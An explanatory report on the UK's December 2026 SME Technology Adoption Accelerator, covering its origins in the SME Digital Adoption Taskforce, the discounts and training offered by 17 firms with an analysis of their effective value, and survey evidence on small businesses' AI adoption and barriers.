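# The UK's SME Technology Adoption Accelerator: AI and software discounts for small businesses from 17 firms

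## What did the government announce, and where did the idea come from?

The SME Technology Adoption Accelerator is a collection of discounts, free trials and training courses that 17 technology and finance firms are offering to small businesses in the United Kingdom. The government announced it on 1 December 2026. "SME" stands for small or medium-sized enterprise, which in British usage means a business with fewer than 250 employees. SMEs range from manufacturers with a couple of hundred staff and a finance department to micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, and sole traders, who run a business in their own name and are personally liable for its debts.

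The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, in *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), promised help with digital tools and AI to "tens of thousands" of small businesses, singling out small retail, hospitality and leisure firms on the high street. Even 99,000 firms, at the top of that range, would be under 2 per cent of the country's 5.7 million SMEs, the minister's figure in *Government sets out next steps for Small Business Plan* (2026), a summary by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, and Lord Leong, the Minister for Small Business and Enterprise, put their names to the press release. *BT and Small Business Britain extend AI push as accelerator launches* (Young, 2026) reported that the launch headlined the Backing Your Business Festival in Westminster, part of a cross-government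 campaign of the same name.

Start-up accelerators are usually courses of several months that take in a batch of young companies, give them mentors and often take shares in return. This one has no intake or common curriculum, so the name could mislead. The department gathered the suppliers' offers on one campaign page of business.gov.uk, the government's website for business advice. Business owners take up each offer on the supplier's terms, which vary a good deal, as Business Quarter noted in *Government launches SME technology adoption accelerator* (2026). Of the reasons businesses give for not investing in technology, the department listed not knowing where to look as the first, which is why it put the offers on a single page.

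Most of the tools are ordinary. Accounting software records sales and expenses and helps with tax returns. Customer relationship management (CRM) software keeps a firm's customer records in one place, so all staff can see who bought what and who is waiting for a call. E-commerce tools let a shop sell online, and resource planning software tracks things like stock, orders and staff time. AI assistants are the newest addition. They include programs such as ChatGPT that draft text and answer questions, and features inside other products that summarise meetings or answer phone calls. The department's headline was about AI, but the offers also include broadband, card payments and bookkeeping.

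The department's long name was only four months old. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments. The Department for Business and Trade gained a bigger role in science and innovation and a new name to reflect it, while AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Reynolds returned as business secretary in the same reshuffle, according to Jones (2026) in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. The Department for Business and Trade mentioned throughout the earlier history is the same body under its old name.

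### The Taskforce

The idea goes back to Help to Grow: Digital, a failed government software voucher scheme for SMEs that closed early, in February 2023. Ministers later wrote that its evaluation had inspired them to create the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce. In September 2023 techUK, the trade association for technology companies, also published a plan developed with the accounting software firms Intuit, Xero and Sage. According to techUK's *Industry-led SME Digital Adoption Taskforce release final report with UK Government response* (2025), they wanted an industry-led forum and a minister responsible for digitisation. They got something close to both within two years.

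The then chancellor created the Taskforce in the Spring Budget of 2024, and the Department for Business and Trade launched it that April. Its 13 members came from business groups, charities and suppliers, and some of those suppliers now have offers in the accelerator. The chair, Phil Smith, had run the networking company Cisco in the UK and Ireland for a decade. After the change of government in July 2024, the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, extended the Taskforce's remit and asked for an interim report.

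At the start AI was not the main subject. On its page about the group, *SME Digital Adoption Taskforce*, the government described the focus as "mass-market, basic digital technology" and gave CRM, resource planning and e-commerce as examples. By February 2025 the members had come to see AI as a possible way into all the rest. In the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce's *Interim report* (2025) they looked to Singapore and New Zealand, where governments had combined guidance, training and money over several years, and made five recommendations:

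- a single point of accountability in government
- an AI-powered support tool for SMEs
- better data on adoption
- behavioural research into what makes owners adopt technology
- common standards for electronic invoices

The members wanted government to use its power to bring companies together, but a joint initiative with industry was not yet on the list. They also wanted to begin with firms of 10 to 49 employees that had already shown they were open to business support.

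The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce (2025) submitted its final report in June 2025, and the government published it on 31 July alongside its own Small Business Plan. The Taskforce set out two ambitions for 2035. The first was for the UK's SMEs to be "the most digitally capable and AI confident in the G7". The second was to build on the country's strength in technology and AI by spreading that expertise to small firms and making products that suit them better.

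Neither ambition has a numerical target. For the first, the members proposed to measure progress through better access to data, regular feedback from stakeholders and "iterative policy development", but this approach sets no end point. "AI confident" is especially hard to define. The February draft used "digitally confident and AI enabled". The later version applies "confident" to AI instead of digital tools and drops "enabled", which at least hinted that firms would have the technology in place.

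### Nine of the ten recommendations

The final report also contained ten recommendations, each with a timescale and a responsible department. Ministers answered all ten in the policy annex to *Backing Your Business*, the UK government's Small Business Plan. Seven of the replies begin with "We agree", but the government often agrees with the reasoning behind a recommendation and then proposes weaker action than the Taskforce wanted. Two Taskforce members reacted differently to the response. Enterprise Nation, a support network for small firms, was pleased that the government had backed all ten recommendations. Xero welcomed the report but wanted "a faster and bolder response" and warned that, without well-funded action, other countries could outpace the UK.

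The first recommendation led to the accelerator, and its story comes below. These are the other nine, with what followed where that is known:

2. Appoint a minister accountable for SME digital and AI adoption. In July 2025 the government named Baroness Jones, who served in both the business and science departments. A year later the science department was gone, and a joint post of that kind could not outlast it.
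3. Build an online "CTO as a service", AI-powered guidance to stand in for the chief technology officer that a small firm cannot afford. Ministers agreed to define requirements and explore feasibility. In August 2025 officials launched a first public AI tool on business.gov.uk, which the Department for Business and Trade described in *Launching DBT's first public-facing AI feature* (2025). It is a summariser, some way short of an adviser that diagnoses what a firm needs.
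4. Gather evidence across departments on which kinds of financial support work. Ministers agreed to build on what the Taskforce and a parallel technology review had already collected, and did not commit to a separate exercise.
5. Design the Business Growth Service, the umbrella brand for government business support, with technology adoption explicitly in mind. This has partly happened: business.gov.uk is running, the department has put on webinars on subjects such as e-commerce, and the accelerator's page sits on the site.
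6. Run a targeted awareness programme. Ministers promised to pilot messages. ICAEW listed Digital Skills Roadshows with industry for August 2026, and digital tools and AI are one of the four themes in Enterprise Nation's *Small business support in four key areas*.
7. Commission behavioural research, and either rejoin the EU's Digital Economy and Society Index, which compares countries' digital progress, or collect equivalent data. Ministers said they would "explore possibilities" and give an update in spring 2026. It is not clear that they have settled on either course, and without such data nobody can check the G7 ambition.
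8. Carry out economy-wide reforms, among them e-invoicing, digital identity and a more digital tax system. Here there are firm dates. Making Tax Digital, which obliges businesses to keep digital records and report through software, began to apply to income tax in April 2026, and e-invoicing requirements for VAT take effect in April 2029.
9. Work through trusted local and industry partners, such as accountants, bookkeepers and trade bodies. The government has run pilots with the West of England Mayoral Combined Authority and Leeds City Council.
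10. "Test and learn": try things on a small scale, measure them and adjust. The same pilots count towards this one, as does a study that the government commissioned on how SMEs come to adopt technology.

### Recommendation 1 and the accelerator

The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce wanted No. 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, to "lead an effort to co-create a new public-private initiative" that would increase SMEs' adoption of digital technology and AI. It proposed a series of roundtables modelled on Tech City, the campaign that David Cameron's government began in 2010 to build a cluster of technology companies in east London. At the roundtables, major companies and SME leaders would work towards the Taskforce's other recommendations, create an initiative "providing resources, expertise and other capabilities", and aim to agree support for it "over the next year". Elsewhere in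 its report, the Taskforce proposed that the prime minister invite the participants and that they co-design a "public-private vehicle".

The UK government accepted most of this with one change of emphasis. It agreed that government should partner with industry, and promised to convene industry partners "with No10", which commits Downing Street to taking part but doesn't specify who leads.

Several meetings followed. In *Taking small businesses to the heart of Government to talk digital*, Gibbs described leading a delegation of SMEs to discuss with No. 10's business engagement team what stops firms going digital. Gibbs is chief of staff to the Small Business Commissioner, who champions small firms, particularly over late payment. In November 2025 Blair McDougall, by then the small business minister, met business networks, banks, technology firms and small business leaders at Sage's London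 office. According to Enterprise Nation's *What it'll take to get more SMEs adopting technology in 2026* (2025), the group undertook to develop a single umbrella campaign for the separate schemes and to agree a delivery plan for 2026 in follow-up sessions, including some with No. 10. It hoped to have evidence by spring that more small firms were using the tools.

At the report's public launch, also at Sage's premises, Smith argued for a single campaign because existing government schemes, bank initiatives and local projects rarely added up to a clear offer to small firms. Enterprise Nation's *Inside the launch of the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce report* (2025) also records what business owners there wanted, including longer, low-risk trials with proper help in getting started.

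The accelerator's form seems to owe most to another meeting, which the business department held with industry leaders at 10 Downing Street no later than March 2026. According to the Small Business Commissioner, every company there already offered training or support to its small-business customers. Those present discussed how government websites could direct firms to this help and how government could endorse it at events. By December, a government website was directing firms to it, and the government had endorsed it at a festival.

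*UK Gives Small Firms Free AI Training and 95% Discounts* (Faisal, 2026) treats the accelerator as the first recommendation put into practice, and reports Smith's approval of the industry leaders who had come together to offer practical support. Industry's part does seem to match what the Taskforce asked for. Seventeen firms, several of them with no seat on the Taskforce, are contributing resources and expertise. The timing is also reasonable. The roundtables had a year to agree on something, and the launch came 16 months after the report, a period that included a change of prime minister and at least three small business ministers.

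There is less evidence of co-creation. Each supplier has largely brought its own offer, and a few of the offers extend programmes that were already running. An initiative designed jointly by government and industry would presumably include something no supplier could have provided alone, and the clearest candidate here is the web page. No. 10 did not visibly lead the initiative either, as business ministers fronted the launch.

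The choice of channel is also odd. Participants at the November roundtable repeatedly said that accountants, bookkeepers, local chambers and other owners influence a small firm's decisions far more than national campaigns or central websites do, yet the accelerator is a national campaign with a central website. Some of the training is delivered through the British Chambers of Commerce and Enterprise Nation, so the department has not ignored the advice entirely. It has also departed from the interim report's plan to start with firms of 10 to 49 employees that already welcomed support. High-street shops, pubs and cafés may well need the help more, but many have fewer than 10 employees, and they are probably harder to sign up.

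The government may still introduce something closer to the Taskforce's design. Business Quarter distinguishes the accelerator, which makes suppliers' offers available through the government's platform, from the 2027/28 pilot, which is meant to test whether coordinated public and private support gets more firms to adopt technology. When the accelerator launched, the department was still looking for an organisation to run that pilot.

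## What does each firm offer, and what is it worth?

Most of the terms come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which summarised each offer in a line or two. Business Quarter gives the details of Zoom's offer, and *Northern Ireland’s small businesses offered free AI training and discounts* (2026), a local news report from Love Ballymena, gives Sage's. Faisal also names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco and IBM, which brings the count to 17, but describes no offer from them. They could be contributing discounts, courses or something else, so their contributions can't be valued.

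The department gave later dates for Square's offer and some of BT's and eBay's, and presented the others as available from the launch.

| Firm | What it offers | Discount or free period | Limit or target | Start | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No details | – | – | – | – |
| Barclays | AI learning, coaching and events through its Eagle Labs network | No price stated | None stated | Launch | Businesses generally |
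| BT | Business broadband with added security; AI Receptionist, which answers calls; BTnet dedicated connection; training and cyber security advice | 50% off broadband, length unstated; 50% off AI Receptionist for 6 months; no discount stated for BTnet; training free | None stated | Launch; cyber-attack exercises in 2027 | Small businesses |
| Cisco | No details | – | – | – | – |
| Dell | AI workshop, starter kit, follow-up workshop | 30-day free trial of Microsoft 365 | None stated | Launch | SMEs |
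| eBay | AI Activate: ChatGPT Enterprise and training | 6 additional months free | None stated | Throughout 2027 | Programme participants |
| Google | Digital Garage courses; AI events; Career Certificates | Courses and certificates free | 4 events; 5,000 certificate licences | Launch | UK SMEs |
| IBM | No details | – | – | – | – |
| Intuit | QuickBooks accounting software; 45-minute set-up session; "More with AI" course | 75% off for 12 months; session and course free | Course: 15,000 businesses at first | Launch | Set-up session: new customers |
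| Lloyds | AI and data apprenticeships, bootcamps, masterclasses, productivity clinics | Apprenticeships "fully funded" | None stated | Launch | SMEs |
| Mastercard | Online cyber security academy | Free | Aims to reach 1.4 million | Launch | UK SMEs |
| Microsoft | AI coaching, security checks, 30-day AI plans | Free | None stated | Launch | Businesses generally |
| Sage | Accounting software; toolkit; advice and training | 90% off for 10 months; toolkit free | None stated | Launch | Not stated |
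| Square | Card processing without fees; demos and e-learning | Free up to a shared total | 3m in payments across all participants | First quarter of 2027 | "Eligible" firms that start with Square Payments and a Square Card |
| Visa | "AI for Every Business", run by Enterprise Nation | Free, over three years | More than 157,000 | Launch | Micro and small firms in the UK and Ireland |
| Xero | Accounting software, set-up help, webinars; Planday staff scheduling | 95% off for 6 months; free Planday trial, length unstated | None stated | Launch | Planday: hospitality firms |
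| Zoom | Workplace Basic; Workplace Pro | Basic free; Pro free for 30 days, then a discount of unstated size | 15 Pro licences per firm | Launch | Basic: sole traders; Pro: firms of up to 50 people |

### Mostly training

Six of the 14 firms whose terms are known offer only training or advice: Barclays, Google, Lloyds, Mastercard, Microsoft and Visa. Seven others combine training with a free or discounted product, and Zoom offers a product deal without training. The campaign page mostly lists courses, although the press release led with the discounts.

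Only four firms state a percentage discount, and three of them are discounting accounting software. A business can't sensibly use more than one of those three offers. If it's happy with the accounting software it already pays for, it is left with BT's half-price broadband and half-price AI Receptionist, plus whatever Square and Zoom eventually specify. The department's list also includes BT's dedicated BTnet connection but gives no discount for it, so it may be an ordinary BT product.

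All but one of the trials are short. Thirty days is long enough to judge Zoom's meeting summaries, but it's less useful for an office suite such as Microsoft 365, which staff need time to learn. Dell puts its trial between two workshops, which is closer to the supported trials that business owners had asked the Taskforce for. eBay's six extra months of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations, is by far the longest free period. It is open only to people in eBay's programme, presumably businesses that sell on the site.

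Some suppliers have set limits, which vary widely. Google is offering 5,000 free licences, fewer than one for every thousand SMEs in the country, for its Career Certificates. These are online courses that prepare people for entry-level jobs in fields such as data analytics. Visa and Mastercard gave targets instead of caps. Either target is well above the department's "tens of thousands" for the whole accelerator, so officials are presumably not counting those two programmes in full.

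Lloyds is offering "fully funded" apprenticeships in AI and data, but the funding covers only the training. An apprentice is an employee, so a small firm that takes one on must still pay a wage, which will be far larger than any saving on software.

Twelve of the 14 known offers involve AI in some way, all except Mastercard's and Square's. An AI product is the main benefit in only two of them, BT's (AI Receptionist) and eBay's (ChatGPT Enterprise). Several others teach people about AI, and the rest include it in ordinary software. Intuit's QuickBooks has AI features for bookkeeping, Sage includes an assistant called Sage Copilot in all three of its main accounting plans, and Zoom's AI takes notes and summarises meetings. Xero's assistant, Just Ask Xero (JAX), automates routine tasks and sends payment reminders, according to *Xero*, Harris's (2026) review for the advice site Startups.co.uk.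 An owner could buy any of the three accounting packages to file a tax return without ever using its AI features.

### The biggest percentage and the biggest saving

All the software price cuts with stated lengths are introductory, and customers pay the normal price once they end. The headline percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much a business will save. A better measure is the effective discount, which is the saving as a share of the full price over the whole time the customer uses the product. If a discount of *d* lasts *m* months and the customer stays for *n* months, where *n* is at least *m*, the effective discount is *d* × *m* ÷ *n*.

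For Xero, that is 95 per cent × 6 ÷ 12, or 47.5 per cent over one year. The same calculation for the other offers gives:

| Offer | Headline | Over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xero | 95% for 6 months | 47.5% | 23.75% | 15.8% |
| Sage | 90% for 10 months | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Intuit | 75% for 12 months | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| BT AI Receptionist | 50% for 6 months | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

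Xero has the highest headline figure of the three accounting firms, but its effective discount is the lowest for anyone who stays a year or more. Its offer saves 5.7 months' full price. Sage's and Intuit's offers each save nine months' full price, because ten months at 90 per cent off and twelve months at 75 per cent off add up to the same saving.

Xero's customers save the largest share if they leave quickly. Xero's advantage lasts a little over six months against Sage and about seven and a half against Intuit. Very few businesses choose accounting software for such a short time, so the one-year and two-year figures are more useful for most of them.

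Percentages can still mislead if the full prices differ. According to Xero's *Plans built for you to grow*, the company's four main plans cost £18, £39, £55 and £70 a month before VAT. Sage's three cost £20, £43 and £59. The plans don't match feature for feature, but they are close enough to set side by side:

| Plan | Full price per month | Saving from the offer | Cost in year 1 | Cost over 2 years |
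|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xero Ignite | £18 | £102.60 | £113.40 | £329.40 |
| Sage Start | £20 | £180.00 | £60.00 | £300.00 |
| Xero Grow | £39 | £222.30 | £245.70 | £713.70 |
| Sage Standard | £43 | £387.00 | £129.00 | £645.00 |
| Xero Comprehensive | £55 | £313.50 | £346.50 | £1,006.50 |
| Sage Plus | £59 | £531.00 | £177.00 | £885.00 |
| Xero Ultimate | £70 | £399.00 | £441.00 | £1,281.00 |

Sage's list prices are higher than Xero's at every level, but its larger discount makes it cheaper in total over both one year and two. Between the two cheapest plans, Sage's total stays lower for just over three years, until the £2 a month saved on Xero's list price makes up for its smaller discount. An owner whose accountant already works in Xero might reasonably ignore the price difference.

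QuickBooks customers pay the equivalent of three months' full price in the first year, whichever plan they choose. A plan with a list price of £20 a month would cost £60 that year, the same as Sage Start. A QuickBooks plan would be cheaper than Xero Ignite in the first year at any list price below £37.80 a month, which is more than double Ignite's. Over two years, the break-even price falls to about £22 a month.

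These sums assume that prices won't change and that the discount covers the whole bill, neither of which is certain. Xero charges extra for some features, including payroll, which costs £1.50 per person a month on Ignite. Its November promotion excluded these extras. If the accelerator's discount does too, a firm with four employees would pay £6.90 a month for the first six months (90p for the software and £6 for payroll) instead of £24, a discount of about 71 per cent. The prices also exclude VAT. Businesses that aren't registered for VAT can't reclaim it, so their bills will be a fifth higher.

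The smallest businesses have the least to gain. Sage has a free plan for sole traders who aren't registered for VAT, and another at £7 a month for those who also want to manage their tax returns and cash flow. In March 2026, Xero's plan for unregistered businesses also cost £7 a month. A 95 per cent discount on a £7 plan saves £39.90 over six months.

BT's broadband discount can't be valued the same way because its length is unclear. The department gave a six-month period for the AI Receptionist and no length for the broadband offer, whereas Faisal took the six months to apply to both. If the discount lasts for the whole of an ordinary one- or two-year broadband contract, it could be worth two or four times as much as a six-month discount, so it is worth asking BT how long it lasts before signing.

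### What the same suppliers offer everyone else

The value of a discount depends on what a business would otherwise have paid, and few new customers pay full price for accounting software. In late November 2026, a week before the launch, Xero was offering any new UK customer 90 per cent off for six months. The accelerator raises that to 95 per cent, which over the six months saves an extra £5.40 on the Ignite plan and £21 on the most expensive plan.

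Xero has offered 95 per cent off before. Its *Plans to suit your business* advertised that discount for six months to any new UK customer who bought by 31 March 2026. Full prices were lower then, at £16 a month for Ignite and £65 for Ultimate. A new customer in December gets the same percentage off a full price that is between £2 and £5 a month higher. The earlier offer also covered add-ons and usage charges, which would have included the payroll fees.

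Some banks' customers can do better still. Lloyds has told businesses opening a new account that Xero will give them six months completely free, and an Amazon gift card worth £200. The deal runs from 14 July 2026 to 31 March 2027 and has several conditions:

- the business must have a turnover of no more than £3 million
- it must never have subscribed to Xero or tried it before
- for the gift card, it must connect the account to Xero within seven months and pay for at least one month of a plan other than the cheapest

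On Xero's Ignite plan, Lloyds's deal is worth £308 to a business that meets the conditions, three times the accelerator's £102.60. Lloyds is also one of the 17 firms in the accelerator. Santander's *Xero accounting software* describes a similar offer of six free months and a £200 gift card for customers who are new to Xero. An owner who signs up for Xero through the government's page and opens a Lloyds account a month later won't qualify for the Lloyds deal, because they will already be a Xero customer.

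Sage has offered the accelerator's exact terms, 90 per cent off for ten months, to new customers in a "Green Friday" sale. It has also run less generous promotions. One gave six months free, which saves six months' fees rather than nine, and Enterprise Nation's *Sage Accounting* advertises 90 per cent off for three months. The accelerator discount is therefore one of Sage's better public offers, but it isn't unique to the scheme.

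The QuickBooks offer is best compared with whatever promotion Intuit is running on its UK website that day. There will probably be one, given how its two main rivals behave. Zoom's Workplace Basic is the free version of its service, which sole traders could use before the accelerator. The Pro trial might be worth more, depending on the price afterwards.

The discounts could become more valuable once the public promotions end. The department gave no end date for any of the accounting offers, and if they are still available in, say, April, when the sales are over, a new customer would save much more by using them. An owner who doesn't follow software sales might also find a deal on a government website that they would otherwise have missed.

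Much of the training was also already available. Google's Digital Garage is an established set of free courses. Young reported that BT and Small Business Britain, a campaign group for small firms, had run more than 35 free online sessions on digital skills and AI during 2026. Enterprise Nation had pointed its newsletter readers to free courses on the government's AI Skills Hub, including Sage's introduction to AI for businesses. Some of those courses take under 20 minutes.

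Some parts are new, however. Mastercard built its cyber security academy for the launch, and Intuit created "More with AI" as part of the package. Google is adding four events to an existing series, eBay has extended an existing programme, and Barclays is using its existing Eagle Labs network. It is harder to tell how much of what Dell, Lloyds, Microsoft and Visa offer predates the accelerator, because the department described their work but not when it began.

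The newest contributions are mainly courses. Customers don't have to cancel these, but the software subscriptions renew at full price unless the customer cancels.

### Square's 3 million

Square, which makes card readers and payment software, has pledged "up to 3m Gross Payment Volume of collective free processing". Gross payment volume is the total value of the card payments a company handles for its customers, so Square will process up to 3 million in sales (presumably pounds, although the department gave no currency) without charging its fee. Small businesses will save the fees on those sales, not the 3 million itself.

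Square's standard UK fee for in-person card payments has been 1.75 per cent, so waiving it on £3 million of payments would save businesses £52,500. The offer is "collective", so all the participating businesses share this saving, and "up to" means it could be less. If they split £52,500 evenly, a thousand businesses would save £52.50 each, and ten thousand would save £5.25 each.

A café that takes £10,000 a month on cards would normally pay Square £175 a month in fees. Waiving those fees would use up Square's entire pledge in a month for 300 such cafés, or in a year for 25. The pledge is worth about as much as Sage's discounts on 292 subscriptions to its cheapest plan.

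Square has yet to publish the rules that will determine how much each business gets. A limit per business would give many firms a small saving, while a first-come, first-served rule would give most of the money to the earliest and busiest firms. To qualify, a business also has to start using both Square Payments and a Square Card, the company's business debit card. A share of £52,500 would be a poor reason on its own to change card provider, but a new business that was going to choose Square anyway loses nothing by claiming it.

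### A small café in its first month

For example, a VAT-registered café might have an owner, four employees and about two dozen supplier bills a month. The owner does the books on a spreadsheet and finds the campaign page in the first week of December.

Accounting software is the obvious place to start. Xero's cheapest plan, Ignite, allows only ten bills a month, which the café could use up on milk, bread and vegetables alone. It would need Grow, which costs £1.95 for the first month instead of £39. Sage's nearest equivalent, Standard, would cost £4.30 instead of £43. Payroll for the four employees adds £4.50 a month at Xero or £5.55 at Sage, if the discounts don't cover it. With either firm, the café would pay less than £10 before VAT in the first month. Over the first year, the total including payroll would be £299.70 at Xero and £195.60 at Sage.

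The owner then has to move the books across and learn the software, possibly during one of the café's busiest months. Harris found Xero hard to learn at first but easy to use with practice. Xero's set-up help or Intuit's 45-minute session could be worth more to this owner than another few pounds off.

Because it is a hospitality business, the café can also try Planday, Xero's shift-planning tool, for free, though a paper rota may work just as well for four staff. BT's AI Receptionist might be more useful, as it could answer the phone while everyone is serving lunch. The half-price broadband is an easy saving if the café's current contract has ended; otherwise, a charge for leaving early could cancel out the saving.

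The free training is available straight away, and a short AI course and Mastercard's security academy would be reasonable places to begin. The owner of a café with four employees could also ask Microsoft for coaching and a 30-day AI plan, although a business that small may have few uses for AI.

Several offers would be of little or no use to a café in the first month. Square's free processing and BT's cyber-attack exercises don't start until 2027, apprenticeships take longer than a month to arrange, and a café has little need for video meetings or eBay. In that month, the café would save a little under £40 on bookkeeping software, plus half a broadband bill if its old contract has run out.

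## How widely do UK small businesses use AI, and what holds the others back?

About one in five UK SMEs uses AI regularly, according to Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026). The polling company Strand Partners surveyed 1,320 businesses online for the report in May 2026. Respondents were owners, directors or department heads with a say over technology, and Strand Partners made the sample representative by region, size and sector. Enterprise Nation produced the report with Google, Sage, Dell and Square. All four have offers in the accelerator and would gain if ministers believed that small firms need more technology, so the results are worth checking against official figures.

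A lot depends on what counts as using AI. Half of the SMEs had access to an AI chat tool such as ChatGPT. Some 39 per cent used AI at least now and then, 21 per cent used it regularly, and 6 per cent had built it into daily work across the business. If adoption means regular use in the running of a business, as distinct from having a tool or having tried it, the figure to watch is the 21 per cent. (One passage in Enterprise Nation's report gives 39 per cent as the share of firms that don't touch AI, but it is the share that do.)

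The other 61 per cent include firms that have tried AI and given it up. These firms make up 11 per cent of all SMEs, or about one for every two regular users. A discount can persuade owners to try something, which these owners have already done. Roughly another 23 per cent of SMEs plan to adopt AI at some point, and 25 per cent have no plans to.

Only 34 per cent of one-person firms use AI, against 68 per cent of firms with 50 to 249 staff. Sectors differ even more. In information and communication, 74 per cent of SMEs use AI, whereas about 4 per cent of construction firms and 1 per cent of agricultural firms use it regularly. Hospitality, one of the sectors the department singled out, has the largest share of mostly offline firms (16 per cent, against 7 per cent nationally), and 44 per cent of its SMEs have no plans to adopt AI. Yet three-quarters of hospitality firms have tools for taking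 payments in person, the same share as in wholesale and retail, so pubs and cafés do buy technology when they can see its use.

Regular AI use is more common among SMEs in London (30 per cent) and Scotland (27 per cent) than in the North East (10 per cent) and Northern Ireland (6 per cent). These figures are rough, because a sample of 1,320 averages 110 firms for each of the UK's twelve nations and regions, and Northern Ireland's share would be well below that. About a third of firms in Northern Ireland and Wales named limited or unreliable internet as an obstacle, compared with a fifth across the UK, and half-price broadband may lower their bills without improving their connections.

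Ordinary digital tools are much more common than AI. About 57 per cent of SMEs call themselves highly or moderately digital, and 71 per cent have accounting or bookkeeping software, the type of product Intuit, Sage and Xero are discounting. The 22 per cent of firms that still keep their books on paper or in basic spreadsheets probably have the most to gain from those offers. Most of the rest already have accounting software, so for them a discount is a reason to switch supplier.

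### Why other surveys give different answers

In June 2026, 28 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). Among firms with ten or more employees, the share was 35 per cent, up from about 12 per cent in late 2023, but only 10 per cent of the AI users in this larger group said they used it extensively. The ONS figure for wholesale and retail was much lower, at 15.7 per cent, according to IADS's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors*.

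Interviewers for the government's AI Adoption Survey spoke to 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). They found that 32 per cent used AI, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. In the first round, a year earlier, the consultancy Technopolis found that 16 per cent did.

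Estimates from other surveys are far higher. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a membership body, surveyed 904 owners in November 2025 (National Technology, *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*) and found that 55 per cent of small firms used AI (Image Reports, *AI fears despite growth in use*). Worsfold, Intuit's in-house economist, put regular use at around 70 per cent in *Britain's AI ambitions are growing, but are businesses keeping pace?* Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The UK share in that research was 71 per cent, according to the ONS.

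| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation | May 2026 | SME decision-makers, online | Regular use | 21% |
| Enterprise Nation | May 2026 | The same people | Any use | 39% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Firms with 0 to 9 employees | Any of a list of AI technologies | 28% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Firms with 10 or more | Any of a list of AI technologies | 35% |
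| Government's AI Adoption Survey | January to April 2026 | Businesses of all sizes, by telephone | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| FSB | November 2025 | Small business owners | Using AI | 55% |
| Intuit | 2026 | UK businesses | Regular use | About 70% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Senior executives | At least one AI technology | 71% (UK) |

Estimates vary partly because surveys word the question differently. The ONS asks about specific technologies and counts a business that uses any of them, however lightly. Even regular use can take up little time. More than two-thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

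Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may count any use of AI in the company, and surveys that include large companies give a higher average because those companies use AI more. Some employees use chatbots without their employer knowing much about it. In May and June 2026, 55 per cent of working people told the ONS that they used AI for work or education.

Survey results can also depend on how firms are contacted. For *Understanding technology adoption among UK SMEs* (2025), Stratton, Whelan and colleagues at the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 SMEs online for the government in late 2024 and another 1,001 by telephone in early 2025, leaving out sole traders both times. They found that 6 per cent of firms surveyed online used no digital technology, compared with 21 per cent of those surveyed by telephone. Strand Partners' survey was also online, so it reached only people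 who were already online, and the true share of SMEs using AI regularly could be below its estimate of 21 per cent.

Small firms aren't closing the gap with large ones in AI use. Using ONS data for 2025, *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 per cent of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 44 per cent of those with 250 or more. By June 2026 the shares were 28 and 49 per cent.

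### Is the UK behind its competitors?

The department's launch press release described the UK as lagging its competitors, but Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI* called the country's small firms "mid-table". It put UK adoption at roughly a fifth of firms, level with the EU (20 per cent in 2025), the average for advanced economies (20.2 per cent) and the United States (around 18 per cent). Denmark (42 per cent), Finland (38 per cent) and Sweden (35 per cent) were far ahead.

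The UK figure in that comparison is already out of date. Enterprise Nation based it on its own figure of 21 per cent and the government's 16 per cent, which has since doubled. The newer official figures, 28 to 35 per cent, would put the UK above last year's EU average and at best level with Sweden's figure for last year. AI use has presumably risen in other countries too, and they don't all ask the same survey question.

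Research designed to compare countries is a better guide. The ONS cites work by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found around 36 per cent of UK workers used AI in their jobs in early 2026, compared with 43 per cent in the US and lower shares in France, Germany and Italy. Executives reported AI use at 78 per cent of US firms and 71 per cent of UK firms. The UK trails the US and probably the Nordic countries in AI use, but leads the other large European economies.

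The department's claim is better supported for digital technology in general. Stratton and colleagues quoted a ranking that placed the UK sixth in the G7. The Taskforce's ambition was also about the G7, which has no Nordic members, so the UK would need to catch up with the US on AI.

### What gets in the way

Strand Partners let firms name several obstacles, so the 53 per cent for cost is the share that named it as one of them. A caption in Enterprise Nation's report instead presents it as the share that found cost the biggest barrier.

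| Barrier | SMEs naming it | Would a discount help? | Would training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of software and setting it up | 53% | Partly, until it runs out | No |
| Lack of skills | 46% | No | Yes |
| Data protection or privacy | 38% | No | Partly |
| No time to learn and set up tools | 37% | No | Set-up help would; courses take time |
| Cyber security risk | 33% | No | Yes |
| Doubt about whether it pays off | 32% | A little, by making a trial cheaper | A little |
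| Lack of trusted advice | 30% | No | Only if it's impartial |

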